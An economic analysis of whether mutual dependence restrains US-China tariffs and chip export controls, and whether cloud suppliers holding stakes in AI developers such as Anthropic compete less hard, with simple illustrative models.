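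In another simulation, Blanchard and colleagues removed all international trade in inputs. The average tariff rose from 5% to 9.25%, and countries almost stopped offering particular partners lower tariffs. They also estimate that cheaper trade in inputs lowered average tariffs by about 2 percentage points between 1995 and 2015, a little under half of the actual fall.

These figures are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because they depend on the large extra weight of 9 that the model gives to companies supplying foreign producers. The model also takes the end of input supplies as given and leaves out national security, the usual reason for ending them. Still, the result suggests that an export control on chips could make a later tariff on Chinese electronics more attractive.

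### Why integration did not stop the tariffs of 2018 and 2025

In 2018 and 2019, the United States put extra tariffs on about two-thirds of its imports from China, raising its average tariff on Chinese goods from about 3% to about 20%. This increase is more than three times the largest gap that Blanchard and colleagues found between trading partners. In 2025, the United States introduced new tariffs on almost every country, including Canada and Mexico, whose manufacturing is closely integrated with its own. The extra tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145% in April, before a truce lowered them to 30% in May.

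Most of the studies cover years in which governments largely followed WTO rules. These studies explain why some partners got bigger discounts from the normal tariff, but can't show what governments would do if they ignored that tariff. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that tariffs would respond about twice as strongly to home content if the normal tariff didn't act as a ceiling. But without the ceiling, tariffs on many partners would also start higher.

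Home content may also have been too small to make much difference, since a country can depend heavily on Chinese goods while contributing little to them. In Ludema and colleagues' data, the parts that countries sold to Chinese export factories were worth on average only about 5% of the finished goods they bought from China. In the earlier numerical example, home content of that size would lower the best tariff only from 20% to 19%, if domestic products had no foreign content.

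Companies also lost one of their ways of preventing tariffs. Antidumping cases normally start with a petition, so companies with factories in China can help prevent them by not joining the petition. The US government didn't need a petition for its main tariffs on China in 2018. It opened the investigation itself, citing Chinese policies on technology and intellectual property. Companies that opposed the tariffs had to persuade the government to stop, which is harder than staying silent.

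Many companies asked for an exemption instead of fighting the tariff as a whole, although Eldes and colleagues found that lobbying was less useful to those with Chinese subsidiaries. Exemptions can weaken opposition to a tariff, because a company that gets one no longer has to pay and may even gain an advantage over competitors that do.

Domestic producers can also object to such requests. Ludema and colleagues (2018) studied an older programme that lets American manufacturers request temporary tariff suspensions on inputs, and found that objections from other companies influenced the decisions. Bown and colleagues cite this as an example of companies at different stages of a supply chain competing for influence.

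The Trump administration's aims may have mattered most. In the trade models, losing a profitable supply chain is a cost, but the administration wanted companies to move production out of China, so some of the disruption that was supposed to discourage the tariffs was part of their purpose. In terms of the earlier inequality, officials gave little weight to v, the value of the existing relationship, and expected a large G, the gain from ending it.

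Shared production had more influence on the details of the 2025 tariffs. In March, the United States taxed most goods from Canada and Mexico, but within days it exempted those that met the rules of the North American trade agreement. For products with at least 20% American content, April's broader tariffs applied only to the rest of their value. A similar American programme had existed for decades. As Ludema and colleagues describe it, companies that send parts abroad for assembly pay no tariff on the value of those parts when the product returns.

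The government also exempted computers, smartphones and chips from the broader April tariffs. AI developers were buying huge numbers of servers at the time, many of which contained chips designed in America and made in Taiwan. A tariff on these servers would have raised the developers' costs and might have reduced the chip designers' sales.

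## Does mutual dependence limit chip restrictions between the United States and China?

The tariff findings don't automatically apply to export controls, and the chip dispute between the United States and China is mostly about inputs that one country refuses to sell to the other. Blanchard and colleagues left export taxes out of their model because governments seldom use them and the US constitution forbids them. They found no general rule even for tariffs on inputs.

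A government that sets a tariff usually wants to help its own producers, and the harm to its suppliers abroad is an unwelcome side effect. A government that restricts exports wants to hold the customer back. The more the customer needs the product, the better this works, so the trade that makes a ban costly also makes it useful. A ban is worthwhile if:

w·L > C + R

L is the rival's loss from the ban, w is how much the government values each unit of that loss, C is its own companies' loss, and R is the loss from retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies earn 10 from selling chips to China (C), Chinese developers would lose 30 without them (L), and w is 0.5. Without retaliation, the ban is worth 15 to the American government, and American companies lose 10. If the chip trade doubles, those figures become 30 and 20. The gain still exceeds the loss, so the extra trade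 has produced no restraint.

Suppose the United States would gain 15 from a chip ban and lose 10 in forgone sales. If China can retaliate by withholding minerals, at a further loss of 8, the total loss rises to 18 and Washington holds back. If the chip trade then doubles and the threat stays the same, the gain rises to 30 and the loss to 28, so the ban becomes attractive again. The loss from forgone sales may also be close to zero while Nvidia has other buyers waiting. Fear of retaliation therefore has to be the main reason for Washington to hold back from restricting chip exports.

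### What each country needs from the other

American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), but China has some 90% of the rare earths that chip production requires. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into magnets that keep working at high temperatures. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%. The United States imports at least 71% of its rare earths directly from China, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*.

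Data centres also contain rare earths, but a Chinese cut-off would probably hurt arms manufacturers first. In July 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most waivers for Chinese minerals from January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026) reports that officials have since privately told large contractors they can still get waivers in urgent cases, because suppliers can't deliver enough missiles and engines without Chinese material. The IEA expects the magnet factories announced outside China to meet well below 20% of non-Chinese demand even in 2035.

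China's AI developers depend on American-designed chips, many of which are in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented data centres abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. It puts the share at about a third for training the most advanced models, which needs large clusters of chips. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. Other estimates of the overall rented share range up to 30%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly a quarter and thinks smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

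Huawei can't yet fill this gap. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who favours tight controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. In *AI American Dream*, he adds that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still lags behind the H100. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of these chips by the end of the year, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). If both sources are right, a full year's output would replace less than two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese developers rent for advanced training. Memory is another obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

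Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China dominates critical raw materials, while the G7 and its partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. Each side can therefore hurt the other, but an American chip ban directly harms Chinese AI developers, whereas a Chinese mineral ban puts pressure on Washington mostly through industries other than AI.

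### The first controls

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened the rules a year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS replaced a limit on the speed of connections between chips with one on performance density (roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size) and extended licence requirements to 43 countries through which chips might reach China. It expanded the controls again in December 2024.

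American officials were optimistic about these measures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called export controls "a new strategic asset", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, will dominate for a century. Anyone who believes this will set w, the value of holding China back, very high.

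The losses of American suppliers didn't stop Washington from restricting chip sales either. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to about zero in a few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), though Beijing's own ban on purchases by its largest technology companies contributed. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) puts Nvidia's loss at $5.5 billion and argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for developing their next products.

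The H20 resembles the customised parts that restrained tariffs in the trade studies, because Nvidia had made it for one market and would have struggled to sell it elsewhere. But the government made the decision, and Nvidia bore most of the loss. The $5.5 billion is also one company's loss from one restriction, so it is weak evidence of what the controls have cost American suppliers as a whole.

China was slow to retaliate with minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only in December 2024, after a new round of American chip controls. The United States already depended on Chinese minerals in 2022, but any fear of retaliation did not stop American officials from restricting chip exports that year.

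### A truce under threat

China put much more pressure on the United States in 2025. After the new American tariffs in April, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* argues that China used the licence applications to win concessions and map its rivals' defence industries. This would illustrate both effects that Farrell and Newman describe, since the same licensing system can cut off a customer and collect information about it.

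In late September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company in which they held at least a 50% stake. On 9 October, China announced far broader mineral controls, which would have covered foreign products if Chinese minerals made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea.

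The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. A law firm's summary, *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* (2025), describes the rule's suspension as being "in return for" China's delay of its mineral controls.

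This is the clearest case in the dispute of the United States giving up a technology control because of what China could withhold. But it did so only after China had shown it was willing to use its minerals as leverage, which fits the coercion view better than the idea that trade discourages conflict. The United States also kept its main chip controls, and Trump said Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, would stay off limits.

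The United States then also held back on measures that the truce didn't mention. *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026) reported that the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American business, limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres, and proposals on Chinese routers and electric trucks. Two of Alper's sources said that leaders at the Commerce Department had told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official, thought that China's willingness to restrict rare earths again "ties the president's hands".

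The evidence for this motive comes from unnamed officials and an outside expert, while the Commerce Department said it was actively using its powers. None of the shelved measures restricted chip exports, and most would have kept Chinese companies out of the American market. Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first administration, warned that holding back would give Beijing new leverage over American data centres and telecoms. In his view, holding back makes the United States more dependent on China, which will force it to hold back again later.

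The truce did not restore normal trade in minerals. The White House had described the new licences as effectively removing all the controls China had imposed since 2023. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said that general licensing requirements remain and that China still bans exports for American military use. US officials have repeatedly complained that rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly and in smaller quantities than agreed.

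In November 2026, both governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China's separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January. Such short extensions give neither side much reason to expect future trade, and that expectation is one of the conditions for restraint in the conditional view.

### The chips that China did not buy

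In January 2026, the United States moved to let China buy better chips. BIS announced in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case, after previously tending to refuse them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The administration also arranged to take a share of the revenue, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. This revenue share is economically close to the export tax that Blanchard and colleagues set aside.

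Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a BIS (2026) statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Jensen Huang's argument for keeping China on American chips. Fear of retaliation was not the official reason. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that when Washington relaxed its limits on some AI chips in 2025, critics suspected that it wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. The same motive may have played a part in 2026, but suspicion about the earlier decision is weak evidence for that.

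China turned the offer down. In the same month, its government told customs officers to block the H200, Jordamøn reports, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it in China. The two governments also set incompatible conditions. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

In a model where both sides want only the gains from trade, a customer that refuses something it badly needs looks irrational. Beijing's refusal makes more sense if it expects to face demands later, as in the model of Clayton and colleagues. Beijing had also invested heavily in a substitute, including through a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund it launched in May 2024. Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese companies.

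Chinese companies still wanted American chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without a decision. The Chinese government was thus willing to let its companies use H200s abroad, but the United States blocked this and was willing to allow the chips only in China, where the Chinese government blocked them.

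Beijing's policy protected Huawei's market at home while Chinese developers trained their models on Nvidia chips abroad. It gave those developers much less protection from Washington, which can pressure a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China. This suggests that Beijing cared at least as much about creating customers for its chip industry as about protecting its developers from a cut-off.

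### The rule on renting chips

Washington restricted the rented chips ten months later, with a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts remote access, which means renting computing power in another country instead of importing the chips. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres outside the United States that use advanced American chips to serve companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. These data centres need a licence above 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The limit covers chips that are already running, so a data centre can break the rule by taking on a new customer.

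The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS will decide case by case. Chinese companies can still rent chips for systems that recommend videos or products, and for now they can use data centres inside the United States.

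WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule restricting remote access and directed BIS to issue it. Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had resisted tighter limits. Some analysts thought that rented access could give the United States leverage if China came to depend on it. China had come to depend on it by November, and the US government chose to restrict it.

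American dependence on Chinese minerals had barely changed since the truce, so it can't explain why Washington acted when it did. The timing probably had more to do with domestic politics. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned from Nvidia after reports about his personal conduct. Some of the reports involved a former executive of a company under investigation for supplying chips to Chinese customers. The election loss and Huang's resignation strengthened the officials who wanted tighter controls.

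Trump also said that month that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within 10 months. The IEA's figures make this very unlikely, but if his officials believed it, they had less reason to fear China's leverage.

Washington tried to avoid openly breaking the truce by presenting the rule as closing loopholes in existing controls, according to an analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. The article describes a tacit bargain in which the United States imposed no new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals. The Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the American description of the rule and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

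Yet China held back from retaliating. It could have let its suspension of the gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but extended it three days before the deadline. A Chinese airline's subsidiary also ordered 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in the Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that China was "having some patience" while American agencies disagreed with one another. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" if the next chip controls went further.

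These comments suggest that China wants to keep its threat for later, but they don't establish that it fears American retaliation. Other explanations are just as plausible. Xi has a good relationship with Trump and wants stable foreign relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Trump had also just persuaded Nvidia to take Huang back, which a former CIA official called a "huge victory" for China. Using the mineral ban would also give American companies a stronger reason to pay for alternatives, so the threat may be more useful to China if it isn't carried out.

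### How much the controls could widen the gap

ChinaTalk estimates that for every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, growth in the country's advanced computing power would be delayed by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Its headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore implies that the rule stops roughly half of the rented computing power. The exception for recommendation systems could let much of the rest through. The company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which has a leading short-video platform.

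Rhodium Group compared two American policies in December 2026. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium believes either policy would first require action against smuggling and unregulated renting. The table shows the ratio of the computing power the United States would have installed to the computing power Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

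| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These scenarios allow a rough test of the claim that controls backfire by speeding up Chinese production. Suppose Chinese production would grow slowly under the transactional policy and quickly under the strict one, entirely because of the controls. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 under either policy. By this measure, even if strict controls sped up Chinese production a great deal, that would only cancel their benefit by 2030, and the United States would have had a bigger lead until then.

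The comparison omits what the United States would lose if China withheld minerals, and what American companies would lose in sales. If China made most of its own chips by 2030, it would have little to fear from further American controls, and its production could keep growing. The results depend heavily on how quickly Chinese chip production grows, which nobody knows.

Rhodium expects Washington to waver between the two scenarios, partly because officials worry about Chinese retaliation and partly because Trump's technology advisers gain and lose influence. If Rhodium is right, interdependence would make American policy less consistent but not much more restrained.

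### Did leverage, lessons or ambition drive the dispute?

Mutual leverage may have produced the truce. American restrictions may have led China to do without American chips, or China might have pursued self-reliance anyway. More than one of these explanations can be true, since the first is about restraint and the others are about why China makes its own chips.

The exchange of October 2025 is good evidence of leverage, because each government suspended a specific export control when the other did. The timing also supports this reading, since Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule only after China had announced its broadest mineral controls. But the leverage produced only a pause in new measures that lasted about a year, and it left the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 in place. Washington then added a major control, the remote-access rule, during the truce without immediate retaliation, which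 may make the next one easier to add.

China's refusal of the H200 does not settle whether restrictions drove its self-reliance. The refusal could reflect an ambition older than the controls, which an offer to lift one of them would not change, or a lesson learned from the controls themselves. A customer that has lost access before may not trust an offer to restore it. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners had learned from repeated American reversals that access could disappear at any time.

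The history before 2022 suggests that self-reliance was an older ambition, at least for the government. China set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014. Huawei had an AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, but TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan, so Huawei was still far from self-reliant. Huawei now relies on SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer in mainland China. American restrictions on Huawei help explain that change, which suggests that they affected how much of the supply chain China tried to bring home.

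Chinese companies provide the best evidence that restrictions also matter. They kept training on Nvidia chips for years while their government urged them to buy domestic ones. But within two weeks of the remote-access rule, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned Nvidia spending for 2027, at least $4.2 billion, to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance planned similar changes. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Chinese companies had treated domestic chips as a back-up and that the rule is likely to make those chips a priority.

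Shifting spending to Chinese chips is easier than making more of them, though. SMIC can expand only slowly, the new rule restricts access to factories abroad, and analysts expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. The controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while the controls on chipmaking equipment limit their supply. Whether the controls seem to be backfiring or working therefore depends on whether one looks at orders or output.

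DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is a stronger test because it is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 matches the leading American models, Chinese developers will have a usable alternative to Nvidia's chips for training, and further American restrictions will hurt them less.

The conditional view predicted that controls would come after credible plans for self-reliance but before substitutes were ready. The remote-access rule fits this timing because it came after China had refused the H200 and before Huawei could replace the rented chips, but the election and the Nvidia scandal explain the timing at least as well. The evidence better supports the prediction that partial controls are more common than complete breaks. The United States left exceptions in its rule, China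 suspended its mineral ban without repealing it, and the two countries kept trading.

A large stock of H200s is reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing lets them in now that its developers are short of computing power, its earlier refusal was probably a tactic it could sustain while they were renting chips abroad. If it keeps them out despite the shortage, it is more committed to self-reliance than the lesson from American restrictions alone would explain. Washington's decisions on data centre licences, due around the time the truce expires, offer a similar test of leverage. Generous licences would be evidence of leverage only if they clearly followed a Chinese threat or concession on minerals, because Nvidia's lobbying could also lead to them.

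## Do companies hold back from rivals they supply or partly own?

When U.S. officials restricted the H20, Nvidia bore most of the loss, but a company that decides to cut off a rival bears the loss itself. If any AI companies hold back from a rival because they do business with it, Google and Amazon should. They rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its Claude models to their cloud customers and own shares in it, while offering competing models of their own.

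### What the suppliers earn and own

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to the final prospectus described in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon's stake had been roughly 9% in October, before it converted some of its notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all the notes would have raised its stake to 23.6%, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

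At the offer price, the two stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The shares carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Google therefore gain when Anthropic does well, but they can't use their shares to make it compete less with them.

| Supplier | Customer | What the customer pays | Supplier's stake in the customer |
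|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 13.4% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.6% |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | None reported |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Worth $135 billion in April 2026 |

OpenAI's payments made up about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter, more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft also supplies Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. That promise has since grown to $44.9 billion.

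Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $10 billion is less than 1% of the company, so Nvidia's interest in Anthropic must come mainly from selling chips.

Some of the contracts are much easier to end than others. Anthropic can leave its agreement with Amazon only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Either company could leave Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

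### Why a supplier may compete less hard

Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and some customers move to Claude. Google loses those sales, but it earns more from Anthropic's cloud use and from its shares in Anthropic. These earnings make the higher price less costly for Google.

Yongmin Chen's *On Vertical Mergers and Their Competitive Effects* (2001) analyses this incentive when a supplier merges with one of two competing customers and keeps supplying the other. Economists had mostly asked whether the merged company would charge the other customer more. Chen pointed out that it also has a reason to compete less hard for that customer's buyers.

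A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the supplier sells A − p + g·r units of its own service at price p, and the rival sells A − r + g·p units at price r. The supplier's best price is:

p = (A + c + g·r + g·(m + s·k))/2

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Units each company would sell if both services were free | 100 |
| c | Supplier's cost per unit | 20 |
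| g | Units the rival gains when the supplier raises its price by 1 and loses one unit | 0.5 |
| r | Rival's price | 80 |
| m | Supplier's profit on the computing power behind each unit the rival sells | 10 |
| s | Share of the rival that the supplier owns | 0.14 |
| k | Rival's profit per unit | 60 |

Without the cloud business or the shares (m and s are zero), the supplier's best price would be 80. With these invented values, it is 84.6. The cloud business accounts for 2.5 of the increase and the shares for 2.1. The rival can then charge a little more too, and prices settle at about 85 for the supplier and 81 for the rival. Both companies' customers therefore pay more because the supplier holds back from competing with its rival.

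Chen noticed that the rival benefits too. The rival may even buy from its competitor when another supplier is slightly cheaper, because buying from the competitor gives it a reason to keep its own prices up. In his model, the size of the price increase depends on how similar the two products are and how much it costs to change suppliers.

A supplier's restraint also depends on whether companies compete by setting prices or by choosing how much to produce. Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington compared the two in *Outsourcing, Vertical Integration, and Price vs. Quantity Competition* (2008). When companies set prices, a supplier has a reason not to cut its own, because its rival would then sell less and buy fewer inputs from it. When companies choose quantities, the supplier takes the rival's output and input purchases as given, so it doesn't have this reason to hold back.

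Anthropic's contracts resemble the second case because they set minimum payments. If Google competes harder, it mainly risks its fees on Claude sales, any spending by Anthropic above the minimum, and the value of its stake in Anthropic.

### When a supplier would cut off a rival

A supplier can do more damage to a rival by refusing it computing power than by cutting prices. In an invented example, cutting off the rival would bring the supplier 10 in extra sales of its own models, but the supplier would lose 4 in cloud profit and the rival's value would fall by 60. If the supplier owns 14% of the rival, it would also lose 8.4 on its shares. Its total loss of 12.4 would exceed the gain of 10, so it holds back.

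Now suppose computing power is scarce and another customer immediately takes the capacity at the same price. The supplier no longer loses the 4, so its loss falls to 8.4. That is less than the gain of 10, so it cuts the rival off.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Gain | Lost cloud profit | Loss on shares | Does the supplier hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, no stake | 10 | 4 | 0 | No |
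| Spare capacity, 14% stake | 10 | 4 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Scarce capacity, 14% stake | 10 | 0 | 8.4 | No |
| Scarce capacity, 23.6% stake | 10 | 0 | 14.2 | Yes |

When capacity is scarce, only the stake restrains the supplier, and it has to be larger than 10/60, or about 17%. Amazon and Google are both below this level, though Amazon would be above it if it converted all its notes. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the example shows why a chip shortage can undo the restraining effect of a very large contract.

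The real amounts also suggest that a stake in a rival matters more than the income from renting it computing power. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Google would lose about $15 billion on paper. Google's minimum income from its cloud contract with Anthropic averages $16 billion to $17 billion a year, but it has to pay for the data centres and electricity out of that. A fall in Anthropic's value would also show up in its shareholders' accounts. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, added $62.9 billion to its reported gains, according to Lichtenberg.

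Even so, these sums are small relative to the companies. Before the shares were priced, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put the stakes at about 5% of Amazon's market value and 4% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would therefore reduce Alphabet's by about 0.4%. If Google's managers expected an advantage over Anthropic to be worth more than that, the stake wouldn't stop them from pursuing it.

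I would expect the number of competitors to matter at least as much.

 

The gain is 10 only if all the customers who leave the rival choose the supplier's own model. If half of them went to OpenAI instead, the gain would be 5, and a supplier with a 14% stake would hold back even when capacity is scarce. Weakening one of several rivals mostly helps the others, especially if the supplier's own models attract few customers.

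A complete cut-off would also break the supplier's contract. If Amazon did this, Anthropic would be released from the rest of its $110 billion commitment and could presumably sue. Delivering capacity late, or giving the best chips to someone else, would be safer for Amazon. Anthropic might suspect Amazon of trying to hold it back, but would struggle to prove it during a shortage.

### Rivals that meet in many markets

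Companies may also hold back against a rival because it can retaliate in another market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with one another in cloud computing, AI chips and models. If Google started a price war in one of these markets, the others could respond in another.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990) showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* that meeting in several markets doesn't always help companies avoid competing, though it can. Suppose two companies meet in two markets, and either would gain 10 from attacking in each. Retaliation would cost the attacker 15 in the first market and 7 in the second. If an attack brings retaliation only in the same market, they hold back only in the first. If an attack in either market brings retaliation in both, a company that attacks in both gains 20 and loses 22, so it holds back in both.

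The threat of retaliation in the first market was stronger than it needed to be, and linking the markets lets the excess help deter an attack in the second. If the attacker lost only 7 to retaliation in each market, it would gain 20 and lose 14 in total, so linking the markets would change nothing. More contact therefore helps only if the markets or the companies differ in the right way.

Airlines provide well-known evidence of the effect. Evans and Kessides's *Living by the “Golden Rule”* (1994) examined fares on 1,000 major US routes and found that they were higher where the airlines also competed with each other on many other routes. People in the industry had said that airlines avoided starting a price war on one route for fear that competitors would retaliate on others.

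AI developers are less able to do this. Airlines can see each other's fares and change their own within a day, but cloud companies' decisions about who gets new chips are largely hidden, and multi-year contracts slow any retaliation. The companies also differ in where they can retaliate. Anthropic, for example, has no large cloud business in which to punish Google. It could threaten to buy fewer of Google's TPUs, but about $400 billion of its computing commitments depend on them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The airline evidence therefore applies better to dealings among Google, Amazon and Microsoft than to their dealings with Anthropic or OpenAI.

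### What the companies did in 2026

Suppliers kept selling to their rivals, and on a larger scale. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in its October filing to $121.3 billion in the final prospectus. Anthropic expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, the Hindustan Times reports. Parekh says that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out.

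Google takes on risk to make such sales. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. A company whose main aim was to weaken competing models would probably keep more of its chips for itself. But Google also competes with Nvidia, and it may be supplying rival model developers to strengthen its position in the chip market, where every developer that adopts TPUs helps it.

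SpaceX is a harder case for the theory. It has no reported stake in Anthropic, its first contract was easy to leave, and other developers would rent its Nvidia chips. In the invented example, such a supplier would cut off its rival. Instead, Anthropic's payments are due to rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion in December, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX expects to gain less from weakening Anthropic than the supplier in the example would from weakening its rival. If Anthropic's customers would mostly turn to OpenAI or Google, xAI would gain little from a cut-off, while the rent is certain.

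There are also signs that suppliers give rivals lower priority. Anthropic has had trouble getting enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026). The final prospectus warns that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This is weak evidence that suppliers deliberately refuse rivals, because companies try to list every risk in a prospectus, and even a neutral supplier would leave some orders unfilled in a shortage.

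Anthropic responded by finding more suppliers. Besides SpaceX, it agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi, citing an earlier draft of the filing. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own chips with Broadcom. Both companies kept buying from their largest suppliers, so these steps look more like insurance than a move to leave them. Developers also limit what rivals can do with their models, and Anthropic for a time quietly reduced its models' performance for customers building their own AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*.

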